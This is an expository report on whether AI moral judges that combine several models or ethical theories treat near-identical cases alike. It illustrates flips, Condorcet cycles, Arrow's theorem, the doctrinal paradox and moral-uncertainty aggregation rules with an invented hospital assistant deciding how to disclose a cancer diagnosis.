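# Consistency of combined moral judges across near-identical cases

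## What a combined moral judge is, and what consistency across cases means

A combined moral judge is a system that combines the outputs of several value models, ethical theories or judge models into one moral verdict. These parts are its components, and the procedure for combining their outputs, such as a majority vote or a weighted sum, is its aggregation rule. In most recent systems the components are language models, which generate text and can also give a numerical rating of how acceptable an action is. The usual reason for combining components is that ethical theories conflict, nobody has shown which is right, and language models often disagree about hard dilemmas, so relying on one theory or model looks arbitrary.

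When the components of a combined moral judge disagree, the verdict depends on which of them prevails, and a trivial change in the case may be enough to change which one does. We can therefore ask whether any such judge treats near-identical cases (cases that differ in one small, specified respect) alike, and whether its preferences among options form a ranking at all.

In an invented example, a hospital gives its clinicians an assistant program for hard conversations. A scan shows that a patient's cancer has spread, and the assistant must recommend one of three options: tell the patient now (T), delay the conversation (D) or conceal the result (C). The assistant has three components. The rules component scores the options against duties such as not deceiving a patient. The outcomes component scores them by how the patient is likely to fare. The care component draws on care ethics, which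 judges conduct by the ties and responsibilities between particular people. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) contrasts care ethics with approaches that start from universal rules or from outcomes.

### The main forms

The simplest rule is a vote, in which each component names an option and the option with the most votes wins. For example, if the rules and care components name T and the outcomes component names D, the assistant recommends T. A vote ignores how strongly each component favours its choice. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a graded alternative. Several language models each scored from 0 to 1 how acceptable the conduct in a dilemma is under a given ethical theory. A statistical procedure then estimated each model's reliability, gave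 more reliable models more influence, and merged the scores into one probability that the conduct is acceptable. A threshold turns that probability into a yes or a no. Yuan and colleagues think that social dilemmas rarely have an objectively correct answer, so they measure each model's reliability against the models' collective judgment.

Weighted sums come from the philosophy of moral uncertainty, which asks how to act when one does not know which moral theory is true. In the terms that Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, use, each theory assigns every option a choice-worthiness, a number for how good the option is according to that theory. Each theory also has a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, which in a system that serves a whole population can stand for the share of people who hold the theory. The judge multiplies and adds:

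expected choice-worthiness of an option = sum, over all theories, of (credence in the theory × choice-worthiness of the option under that theory)

The combined judge then recommends the option with the highest total. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, implemented this with three language models trained on utilitarian, deontological (duty-based) and virtue-ethics examples. Before adding the scores, they divided each theory's scores by their standard deviation, so that a theory with widely spread scores would not dominate the total. They gave the three theories equal weight because philosophers support them in roughly equal numbers. They acknowledge that the labels are loose. For example, the people who rated the "utilitarian" examples considered one person's well-being, whereas utilitarianism counts everyone an action affects. Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026),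 in *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, built a related but more elaborate system. They trained five models, for authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, and combined scores and ranks by plain or weighted averages. Their system produces a written answer, so a change of verdict is harder to define.

In a debate, the components read each other's answers and may revise their own. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had language models assign blame in 1,000 everyday quarrels from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". The models exchanged verdicts and reasons until they agreed or had completed four rounds. When two models answered simultaneously, 9.4% to 17.4% of the debates ended without a shared verdict, depending on the pair. A working system would need another rule to decide those cases.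 When the models answered in turn, the speaking order influenced the result. The design in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* includes an adjudicator whose ethical framework the designer sets explicitly.

A single model also counts loosely as an aggregate if its training data pool the judgments of many people. The best-known case is Delphi, the subject of *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). According to Takeshita and colleagues, its developers compiled about 1.7 million items of commonsense moral judgment and trained one model on them. Because the judgments are pooled before Delphi is used, it has no separate components that could outvote each other or to which a change in its verdicts could be traced. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi as more robust to small changes of context than earlier models, while *Does Moral Code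 Have a Moral Code?* (2022) documents that its answers vary with the wording of the question. Both can be true because the earlier models were not very robust.

### Flips and cycles

A verdict flip is a change of verdict between two near-identical cases. If the cases differ only in the order of their options, it is an order flip. A cycle is a failure within one set of choices, in which the judge ranks A above B and B above C but C above A. This violates transitivity, which requires ranking A above C given the first two rankings.

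A judge can flip without cycling. Let the assistant add up scores out of 10, with equal weights:

| Option | Rules | Outcomes | Care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell now (T) | 9 | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Delay (D) | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Conceal (C) | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The assistant recommends T. A second patient's file matches the first except for the weekday of the scan, but for some unclear reason in its training, the outcomes component now gives D a 9. This raises D's total to 20, so the second patient has to wait for the news. The assistant still ranks the options without cycles for each patient (T, D, C for the first and D, T, C for the second), because each option has a single total.

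A judge can also cycle without flipping. Suppose the assistant only compares options in pairs and, for every patient, whatever the weekday or the wording, puts T above D, D above C and C above T. It never treats two near-identical cases differently, but it has no best option, so its recommendation depends on which pair the clinician compares first. If the clinician compares T with D and then the winner with C, the assistant recommends concealment. If the clinician compares D with C and then the winner with T, it recommends telling. Majority voting over pairs can produce such a cycle even when every component ranks the options without one.

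Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, illustrate the problem of circular choices with a language model that selects military targets. One strike would force civilians to watch soldiers die, another would damage an ally's tanks, and a third would destroy a religious site. The model could give a respectable justification for each pairwise choice, so someone who read its answers one at a time would not notice if the choices formed a circle. If they do, no assignment of numbers can order the targets by wrongness, and the model cannot have been picking the less wrong target each time. Wasson and colleagues add that choices that form a consistent ranking may still come from a process with no moral content.

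### Margins and pivotal components

The margin is the distance between the combined score or vote and the point at which the verdict changes. In the table above, T beats D by a margin of one point. A component is pivotal if a change in its output alone would change the combined verdict. When the components vote two to one for T over D, each member of the majority is pivotal, because the verdict would become D if either one switched. When the vote is unanimous, no component is pivotal.

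In a weighted sum, whether a component can change the verdict depends on how far its scores can move. The outcomes component gives D a 7 and T a 4. It could raise D to 10 and cut T to 0, a swing of seven points, which is more than enough to overturn a margin of one. If the other two components had together put T more than ten points ahead of D, no rescoring by the outcomes component could have changed the verdict, because it can favour D by at most ten points.

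A component's lapse affects the patient only when the combined judge's margin is small enough for the lapse to change the verdict. Something similar seems to happen within single models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) found in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* that edits to a dilemma most often changed a model's verdict when the model had already given different verdicts across runs on the unedited text.

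### When a change of verdict is a fault

"Treat like cases alike" has been a maxim of justice since Aristotle. In *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, Johnson and Jordan (2025) formalized the maxim and concluded that it is not empty, contrary to its critics, but that it demands more than its supporters suggest and settles many cases in ways most philosophers and lawyers would reject. Much of the difficulty is in deciding which cases count as "like". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, any claim of equality raises the question "equal in what respect?"

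Delphi's answers supported both the claim that people should be loyal to relatives who have done something wrong and the claim that an action may be right if it opposes the family's beliefs. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* lists this as an inconsistency, but a defender could reply that opposing a family's beliefs is compatible with loyalty to its members.

Philosophers have a weaker principle that avoids this dispute. On a common view, moral properties supervene on other facts, which means that two cases cannot differ in what is right unless they also differ in something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the slogan as "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". An order flip violates this principle because the facts of the case stay the same, but the assistant's flip over the weekday does not, because the weekday is a difference. When the cases differ,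 a flip is a fault only if the difference is morally irrelevant or too small to justify the change. If the second patient had asked in writing to hear no bad news before a daughter's wedding on Saturday, a move from T to D could have been right.

Many differences between cases are less clear-cut than the weekday or the written request. Wasson and colleagues call reversals caused by presentation order objectively undesirable, but they leave moral specialists to decide whether a model's ranking of values should change with the severity of the violations. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva separate edits that preserve a dilemma from edits that add something to it. If a narrator mentions that friends thought the reaction excessive, the remark may be evidence or only rhetoric, so it is hard to judge whether a changed verdict is an error.

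Experimenters take care to use only changes that are morally irrelevant. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short emotional stories before moral questions but excluded stories about events such as a death in the family, since grief might actually excuse someone from a duty. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, add that a stress test must use edits that could plausibly sway a model, because stability under other edits proves little.

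Two cases with the same stakes could also deserve different verdicts if one of the combined judge's components is less trustworthy in one of them. Szabo and Modgil describe a firefighting robot in a burning hospital that can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of scarce insulin on which dozens may depend. They argue that if the robot has too little time to forecast the consequences properly, it should give its utilitarian component less weight on the insulin option. That seems reasonable, but the same argument could excuse almost any change of verdict after the fact, so the designer would have to set the adjustments in advance.

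Consistency is also harder to define when cases differ in a way that is relevant but tiny. Suppose the patient would want his wife beside him when he hears the news, and she is travelling. D looks right if she is one hour away, and T looks right if she is three weeks away. Between those extremes, cases spaced an hour apart form a series of 504. Any judge that answers D at one end and T at the other must change its verdict between some pair of neighbours, though one hour is a poor reason to treat two patients differently. This is the paradox of the heap, in which no single grain of sand makes the difference. One flip along the series is therefore unavoidable if the judge must always choose D or T. Recommending D at 40 hours, T at 41 and D again at 42 is avoidable and inconsistent, because a longer wait never strengthens the case for delay.

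Computer scientists have a definition of fairness that would forbid even the single flip. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) requires that similar people face similar probabilities of each outcome. If d(x, y) measures how different two people are, and M(x) and M(y) are their probabilities of the various outcomes, the condition is:

distance between M(x) and M(y) ≤ d(x, y)

Two different definite verdicts are at the maximum distance of 1, so a judge without randomness breaks the rule whenever its verdict changes between close neighbours. A judge that randomizes its verdicts can obey the rule by lowering the probability of D gradually from 1 to 0 over the series, by about 0.002 per hour, provided that the chosen measure puts neighbouring cases at least that far apart. But few hospitals would want to explain why a patient near the middle could get different answers on two runs of the same case.

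Choosing the measure raises the same difficulty again. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) questions what this definition means by two people being similar. The condition is also easy to meet in a useless way, since a judge that treats everybody the same always satisfies it. For example, an assistant that always recommended concealment would never flip or cycle. Perry (2023), in *Precedent and Fairness*, writes about courts that follow their own past decisions and holds that fairness favours treating like cases alike if that means treating them correctly. On that view, the second patient gains nothing if the assistant repeats a mistake it made with the first.

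### Why inconsistency matters

The plainest objection to an inconsistent judge is that it treats similar people differently. The second patient waits for a diagnosis because of the weekday, and could fairly complain even if both T and D were defensible. A tired doctor might do the same and be forgiven, but people excuse software less readily. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* quotes Jaques on the reason: "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." The program applies the same quirk to every patient in every hospital that installs it.

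Inconsistent judges are also open to manipulation. If wording can change the verdict, a relative who wants the diagnosis kept quiet can rephrase the question until the judge picks C. This puts people who do not know the trick, or who write badly, at a disadvantage. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva saw about a quarter of verdicts flip when they retold a story from another point of view, and they worry that outcomes will depend on skill in presentation. A clinician also cannot supervise an assistant they cannot predict, because its good record on past patients is then little evidence of how it will handle the next one.

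### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Testing the components separately does not show whether the combination is consistent. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) showed that classifiers that are fair in isolation do not necessarily make a fair system, and that a careful designer can build a fair system from components that look unfair. Theorems and worked calculations of this kind establish what an aggregation rule can or must do, but not how often the problem arises in real cases. Multi-member courts have produced many real combined verdicts, but the judges are human and the cases were not designed to be near-identical.

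Benchmarks that change one detail of a moral case measure flips directly, but mostly in single models, and such a flip would alter a combined verdict only where that model is pivotal. Even if every model passes a transitivity test, the panel may fail it, because a combination can cycle when none of its components does. Yuan and colleagues and Sachdeva and van Nuenen study panels of models, but they mainly report how far the models agree, not whether their joint verdict stays the same when a detail changes. Training experiments, and methods that fit a single scale to a judge's choices, can show whether a designer can reduce inconsistency and what trade-offs that involves. A judge that always answers C would pass most of these tests, so the quality of the verdicts needs a separate check.

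## Why consistent components can produce an inconsistent whole

Suppose the hospital assistant has a patient whose daughters have begged the doctors to say nothing. The rules component ranks the options as it did before: tell now, delay, conceal (T, D, C). The outcomes component still ranks them D, C, T. The care component gives heavy weight to the daughters' plea and puts C first, but it puts D last, because during a delay the patient would be reading the truth off her daughters' faces. Its ranking is C, T, D. Each of the three rankings is consistent. The assistant now compares the options in pairs and goes with the majority each time:

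| Pair | Rules | Outcomes | Care | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T or D | T | D | T | T |
| D or C | D | D | C | D |
| C or T | T | C | C | C |

The majority prefers T to D, D to C, and C to T, so no single ranking fits all three results. This happens because a different pair of components forms the majority in each vote, and every component is outvoted once. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785, and specialists in social choice theory, the study of rules for collective decisions, call the result a Condorcet cycle.

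Suppose three patients have the same illness, similarly anxious daughters and the same three rankings from the components, and differ only in which option their circumstances rule out. The first patient will get her results by post in a fortnight, so nobody can conceal them, and the assistant tells her now rather than delaying. The only doctor who may give the second patient the diagnosis is away until Monday, so she cannot be told now, and the assistant recommends delay over concealment. The third patient flies home tonight and will not be back, which rules out delay, and the assistant conceals the result rather than telling her. Anyone who accepts from the first two verdicts that telling is better than delaying, and delaying is better than concealing, should want the third patient to hear the truth, yet two of the three components support each of the three verdicts.

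No component changed its ranking because of the arrangements, so the contradiction comes entirely from the voting, even if the arrangements matter morally.

There is a strong case for majority rule when there are only two options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is then the only rule that handles every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds to a changed vote in the direction of the change. With three or more options, majority preferences can form a cycle, which is impossible with two.

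### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other rule for combining rankings would do better. He did not test rules one by one. He wrote down conditions that a good rule should meet and asked which rules met them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five, which for a combined moral judge come to this:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer for every combination of rankings the components could supply.
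- Social ordering: the answer is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every component ranks one option above another, the combined ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no component whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others think.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the combined ranking of two options depends only on how the components rank those two.

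Arrow proved that when there are at least three options and more than one component, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting over pairs meets all of them except social ordering. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) reviews proofs that any rule meeting weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship, not only majority voting, must turn some combination of rankings into a cycle.

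Independence is the least obvious of the five conditions. In Arrow's version, all the options stay available, but the components' opinion of a third option changes. The Borda count violates this condition, as an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows for the hospital case. The example has a fourth option, R, which refers the patient elsewhere. Each component gives four points to the option it ranks first, three to the next, then two, then one. If the rules component ranks the options T, D, C, R, and the outcomes and care components both rank them D, T, C, R, then D beats T by 11 points to 10. If the rules component then changes its ranking to T, C, R, D, D falls to 9 points and T wins with 10. The verdict between T and D has flipped, even though every component still ranks those two in the same order. The Borda count can never cycle, because each option has one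 total, but it introduces this new kind of flip.

The proof of Arrow's theorem relies on decisive groups of components. A group is decisive if the combined ranking puts one option above another whenever every component in the group does, however the other components rank them. By weak Pareto, the group of all components is decisive. The proof shrinks this group, while keeping it decisive, until it contains only one component, which is then a dictator.

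The first step is to show that a group of components with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose the group gets its way on T over D even when all the other components oppose it. Now suppose the group ranks the options T, D, C, while the others put D above both T and C. The combined ranking puts T above D because the group gets its way, and D above C because everybody agrees, so it must put T above C. This holds however the others rank T against C, and by independence only the components' rankings of those two options affect the result. The group therefore gets its way on T over C as well. Similar steps extend its power to all the remaining pairs.

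Next, suppose a decisive group has more than one member, say rules and care, and the three components have the rankings that produced the cycle. Rules and care both put T above D, so the combined ranking does too. If it also puts C above D, it follows care alone, because rules and outcomes both put D above C. If it does not put C above D, then C must be below T, and the combined ranking follows rules alone, because outcomes and care both put C above T. Either way, one component has decided the order of one pair against all the others, which makes it decisive on every pair. A larger group splits into two parts in the same way, and the argument repeats. *A Behavioral Arrow Theorem* (Miller and Rachmilevitch, 2012) uses the same split to prove an extension of the theorem.

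The theorem guarantees only that some combination of rankings will produce an inconsistent result. It does not establish how often such combinations occur. Easterbrook's *Ways of Criticizing the Court* nevertheless uses it to argue that critics cannot demand consistent decisions from the US Supreme Court.

Arrow's theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings and ignore strength of preference. Adding up scores, as the assistant did in its earlier table, never produces a cycle. But the economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring strength of preference escapes Arrow's result only if the measurements are also comparable between people. For the assistant, a seven-point gap from the rules component would have to mean about the same as a seven-point gap from the outcomes component. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, remarks that the theorem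 rests partly on an assumption of incomparability that may not hold for AI systems. A designer can make every component score from 0 to 10, but it is much harder to establish that the numbers mean the same thing across components.

Verbal grades need less than that. Here the components keep the rankings that produced the cycle, but each also grades the options, and the assistant takes the middle grade:

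| Option | Rules | Outcomes | Care | Middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | excellent | terrible | good | good |
| D | acceptable | good | acceptable | acceptable |
| C | terrible | poor | excellent | poor |

The resulting order is T, D, C, and removing one option doesn't change the order of the other two. The method works only if "good" means roughly the same to every component. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if graders may have very different thresholds, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies again. Grading also doesn't prevent flips, since D wins if care's grade for T drops from good to poor.

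The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that the theorem does not apply to moral criteria. A moral criterion, unlike a person, always ranks the same options the same way, so there is no reason to demand a rule that handles every conceivable combination of rankings. This is a good reply if the criteria are written principles. It is weaker if the components are language models, because a model that stands in for a principle can change its ranking when someone rewords the case.

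Another option is to give up on a complete ranking. Allan Gibbard proved that if only strict preferences have to be transitive and Arrow's other conditions still hold, there is a fixed group of components whose shared preferences the assistant always adopts. He also showed that each member of the group can block any preference it opposes. If the group consists of all three components, the assistant has no preferences in the case of the anxious daughters, because the three don't all rank any pair of options the same way.

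Eckersley would rather have the system leave some comparisons open. He proves that when ethical principles conflict in a cycle, leaving only one open is never enough. If the assistant ranks T above D and D above C, it cannot leave open whether T ranks above C. It has to leave at least two of the three comparisons open, for instance by ranking T above D but not ranking C against either. It then needs a policy for those cases, such as asking a human or choosing at random, and Eckersley concedes that none of the candidate policies is ideal.

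### When disagreement runs along one line

Cycles arise only when the components disagree in a particular way. The options can be placed on a line by how soon the patient learns the truth, with T first, then D, then C. Preferences are single-peaked if every component has a favourite point on the same line and ranks options lower the further they lie from it in either direction. Rules fits this pattern with its peak at T, and outcomes fits it with its peak at D. Care doesn't fit, because its favourite is C but it ranks D, the middle option, below T.

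If care had ranked the options C, D, T, majorities would have preferred D to C, D to T and C to T, which is a consistent order. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority preferences always form a consistent order when voters' preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, which here is outcomes, because its favourite lies between those of the other two.

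No ordering of the options along a line makes the preferences in the original case single-peaked. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau, 2025) leaves the proof as an exercise. When preferences over three options are single-peaked, no component ranks the middle option last. In the cycle, each option is some component's last choice, so none of them can go in the middle.

An even number of components causes a smaller problem. Suppose the assistant has only two components, rules and outcomes. Both prefer D to C, but one ranks T first and the other ranks it last. T then ties with both D and C, even though D beats C. Hervé Moulin's solution is to add a "phantom" voter with a fixed, single-peaked ranking. This restores a proper order, but in a panel of two the phantom settles every disagreement.

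Single-peaked preferences tend to arise when everyone cares about the same feature of the options, such as cost or, in politics, position between left and right. They are less likely in a judge that combines moral theories, because designers pick theories that focus on different features. May argued in 1954 that individuals, too, can be expected to have circular preferences when several criteria conflict. A panel of models that apply the same policy with different degrees of strictness would probably produce fewer cycles. Debate may also help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes moves people's preferences towards a single-peaked pattern.

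### Voting on reasons and voting on verdicts

Components can also give reasons for their judgments, and majority votes on those judgments and reasons can be inconsistent too. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) distinguish preferences from judgments. If one person prefers meat and another fish, neither is wrong, but if they disagree about which is healthier, at least one of them is wrong. On this account, most moral verdicts are judgments. Their best-known example, as List (2009) describes it in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, is a breach-of-contract case before three judges. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if the contract forbade the action and the defendant did it.

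| | Did the contract forbid the action? | Did the defendant do it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | liable |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | not liable |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | not liable |
| Majority | yes | yes | not liable |

In the doctrinal paradox, each judge applies the law correctly, yet a majority accepts each of the two conditions for liability while a majority rejects liability. The defendant loses if the court votes on each condition and derives the verdict from the results, but wins if it votes directly on liability.

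The two procedures also respond to different changes. Suppose Judge 2 comes to think that the contract did not forbid the action after all. Judge 2 still votes "not liable", so a vote on the conclusion comes out the same. But the first premise no longer has a majority, so a court that votes on premises now finds for the defendant. When a combined judge votes on reasons, then, a component can change the combined verdict without changing its own, and a test that records only each component's verdict would not show the cause of the flip.

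Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a group must judge two propositions and also whether both are true. No rule can simultaneously accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, always return a complete and consistent set, give all members equal weight, and decide every proposition by the same criterion, using only the members' judgments on that proposition. Condorcet's paradox is a special case in which the propositions are "T is better than D", "D is better than C" and "C is better than T". Any two can be true together, but all three cannot if "better than" is transitive. List explains that majority judgments can be inconsistent whenever the group is judging three or more propositions that cannot all be true together, even though any smaller selection of them can.

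Whether it is better to vote on the premises or on the conclusion depends partly on which errors matter. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2001) builds on work by Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who assumed that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right about a given premise, and that these judgments are independent. Suppose three voters are each right about each premise 60% of the time. If both premises are true, voting on the premises reaches the correct conclusion in about 42% of cases, compared with about 30% for voting on the conclusion. If just one premise is true, voting on the conclusion does better, at about 85% compared with 77%.

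The gap grows in large panels. When both premises are true, the majority on each premise is almost certainly right, but a single voter accepts both only 36% of the time, so a majority vote on the conclusion almost certainly gives the wrong answer. The conclusion vote fails this way whenever the voters' accuracy on each premise is below about 71%. Voting on premises is also never worse than voting on the conclusion at reaching the correct conclusion for the correct reasons.

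Suppose the hospital permits concealment only if the patient has asked not to hear bad news and the news would harm her. Having the components vote on the conclusion is more cautious than having them vote on each condition separately, because it permits concealment only when the same majority accepts both conditions. That is a reason to prefer it if wrongly hiding a diagnosis is worse than wrongly disclosing one. But the assistant may then refuse to conceal a result even though most of its components accept each condition, and it has no explanation to offer the family.

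The calculation also assumes that there is a correct answer, which Yuan and colleagues doubt for most social dilemmas. Voting on reasons requires the components to accept the same test. A panel of models applying one written policy could do that, but components that judge by rules, by outcomes and by care could not, because they differ on which considerations count.

### More consistent components, less consistent whole

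The obvious remedy is to make each component more consistent. Kornhauser and Sager thought this would work for courts, at least in the sense that if each judge acts consistently from case to case, the court will too. They denied that coherent judges ensure a coherent court, because the court's coherence depends on how the judges' ideas of coherence fit together. Their claim about consistency is plausible for flips, since a fixed rule without randomness gives the same verdict in two near-identical cases if no component's output changes between them.

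Miller and Rachmilevitch (2024), in *Inconsistency on Multimember Courts*, argue that making judges more consistent could make a court less so. The same can happen with majority voting in the hospital example. Suppose rules ranks the options T, D, C and outcomes ranks them D, C, T, as before, but care is circular and prefers T to C, C to D, and D to T. Outcomes and care prefer D to T, rules and outcomes prefer D to C, and rules and care prefer T to C, so the majority order is D, T, C, which is consistent. If an engineer then retrains care to have the consistent ranking C, T, D, the three components become the ones that produced the Condorcet cycle, and the assistant is inconsistent even though each component is consistent.

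The theorem generalizes this to other rules. Miller and Rachmilevitch drop the assumption that individual preferences are transitive and allow any measure of rationality under which a transitive ranking is more rational than an intransitive one. They require that when every member's preferences become more rational or stay equally rational, the group's preferences do not become less rational. No rule meets this requirement together with unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship.

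Making components consistent is still sensible on average. Of the six consistent rankings that care could have adopted, only C, T, D produces a cycle. If three components each settled every pair of options by tossing a coin, their majority would cycle a quarter of the time. If each instead drew a consistent ranking at random, it would cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 5.6% of the time. But the engineer has to test the assistant again after retraining care, because the new cycle will not show up in care's better score.

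### How often cycles arise

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) reached a similar figure in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, which studies people who rank a language model's possible responses to a prompt. Developers often use such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score. Liu and colleagues prove that, leaving ties aside, scores can match the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and when Liu and colleagues drew random mixes of people holding these rankings, about 6% of the mixes produced a cycle.

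The doctrinal paradox may be more common. List calculated that if three judges are each equally likely to hold any of the four consistent sets of judgments, the paradox occurs 9.4% of the time, and that this rises towards 25% as more such judges join the panel. In very large panels, small departures from equal likelihood push the figure towards either 100% or zero, but with three judges, changing the likelihoods by a percentage point or two hardly affects it.

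With many options, cycles become hard to avoid. Liu and colleagues prove that for three or more people the probability of at least one cycle is no lower than

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where n is the number of responses and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast. The reason is largely that the number of triples grows so quickly. Ten options contain 120 triples, and if three people rank the options at random, about seven of those triples will cycle on average. Any larger cycle also contains a cycle of three, provided there are no ties, so a tester who wants to find cycles needs to check only triples.

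A cycle among some of the responses may be harmless. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them, so there is still a best answer. Such winners also become rarer as the number of responses grows, though much more slowly. With three people, the chance of a winner falls roughly with the square root of the number of responses, so quadrupling the responses roughly halves it.

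These results depend on how people's rankings are formed. The simplest version assumes that each person is equally likely to hold any ranking, which Liu and colleagues admit can be unrealistic. Their more general version gives each response a weight. Each person picks a favourite at random, with heavier responses more likely to be picked, then picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. This allows some responses to be more popular than others, but the weights must stay within fixed bounds as the number of responses grows, and everyone must draw independently using the same weights.

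Real disagreement is probably more orderly than random rankings. Cycles seem to be rare in actual elections, although Liu and colleagues point to some in real data. If an odd number of people rank tax rates and their preferences are single-peaked, there will be no cycle, however many rates are on offer. Language models that learned from similar text may also agree more often than independent random rankings would. But a designer who combines rival moral theories has chosen components that disagree for different reasons. The number of options also matters, because any three of them could form a cycle. An assistant that picks from T, D and C has only one such triple, while one that compares 50 drafts of what to tell the patient has 19,600.

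## How the rule for combining moral theories decides when the verdict swings

A cycle needs at least three options, but a verdict can flip with only two. Suppose the hospital assistant has to decide whether concealing a result would be wrong. The rules component puts the probability that it is wrong at 0.95, the outcomes component at 0.52 and the care component at 0.20. A majority vote forbids concealment because two of the three probabilities are above 0.5, and averaging forbids it because the mean is 0.557. If a change of wording then moves the outcomes component from 0.52 to 0.48, the majority vote permits concealment, but averaging still forbids it because the mean falls only to 0.543.

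The average is sometimes less steady than the vote. Suppose the three figures are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.38 for one patient and 0.57, 0.57 and 0.38 for the next. The vote is two to one against concealment both times, but the average rises from 0.493 to 0.507, so averaging permits concealment for the first patient and forbids it for the second.

A vote flips when a pivotal component crosses one half, however far away the others are, and in the first example the outcomes component was only 0.02 from the line. An average flips when the components' combined movement carries it across one half. In the first example the three figures had to fall by a total of 0.17, and in the second they had to rise by a total of only 0.02. Averaging therefore protects against one wavering component but not against small shifts in the same direction, which seem likely when the components are language models trained on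 similar text. A component with an extreme figure also has a large influence on the average. If the rules component in the first example had dropped from 0.95 to 0.75, no vote would have changed, but the average would have fallen to 0.49.

### Following one theory, counting support or adding up

These figures share a scale because each is a probability, but moral theories often have no common scale. Philosophers have proposed several rules for how people who divide their credence among such theories should choose. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares some of these rules on the case of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. Another 30% goes to a version that also counts vertebrates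 but not clams, which favours the linguine. A version that counts all animals has 10% and favours the curry. The remaining 20% goes to a rule against eating pork, which permits either of the other dishes.

My Favourite Theory follows whichever theory has the highest credence, so Kira orders the pie. My Favourite Option picks the option most likely to be permissible:

support for an option = sum of the credences of the theories that permit it

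Under My Favourite Option, the linguine wins with 50%, against 40% for the pie and 30% for the curry. Newberry and Ord give no scores for maximising expected choice-worthiness, the weighted sum from the start of the report, but they expect it to favour the curry, because eating pork or clams is seriously wrong under some of the theories and none of them includes a strong objection to lentils. The same beliefs therefore lead to three different dinners under the three rules. If six points of credence moved from the rule against pork to human-only utilitarianism, the result under My Favourite Option would switch to the pie, by 46% to 44%, but the result under My Favourite Theory would not change.

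The size of a swing also depends on the rule. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, describes a doctor with one vial of a drug, a sick man and two sick chimpanzees. The whole vial would cure either the man or both animals, and splitting it would almost cure the man and half-cure the chimpanzees. The doctor is evenly divided between thinking that chimpanzees' welfare counts for nothing and thinking that it counts as much as human welfare. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both rule out splitting, because on each view it is second best and therefore wrong. At even credences they are indifferent between the two whole-vial options, so the slightest change in credence decides who gets the drug. On MacAskill's figures, splitting has an expected choice-worthiness of 149 and neither alternative scores more than 100. Splitting still scores highest at any credence in the chimpanzees'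 importance from about 1% to 99%.

That steadiness depends on having a very good compromise. Suppose one option is worth 9 on the first theory and 1 on the second, another is worth 1 and 9, and a compromise is worth 4.5 on both. Whatever the credences, one of the extreme options has an expected value of at least 5, so the weighted sum never picks the compromise. Its verdict jumps from one extreme to the other when the credences cross one half. Newberry and Ord count this reluctance to compromise against the weighted sum.

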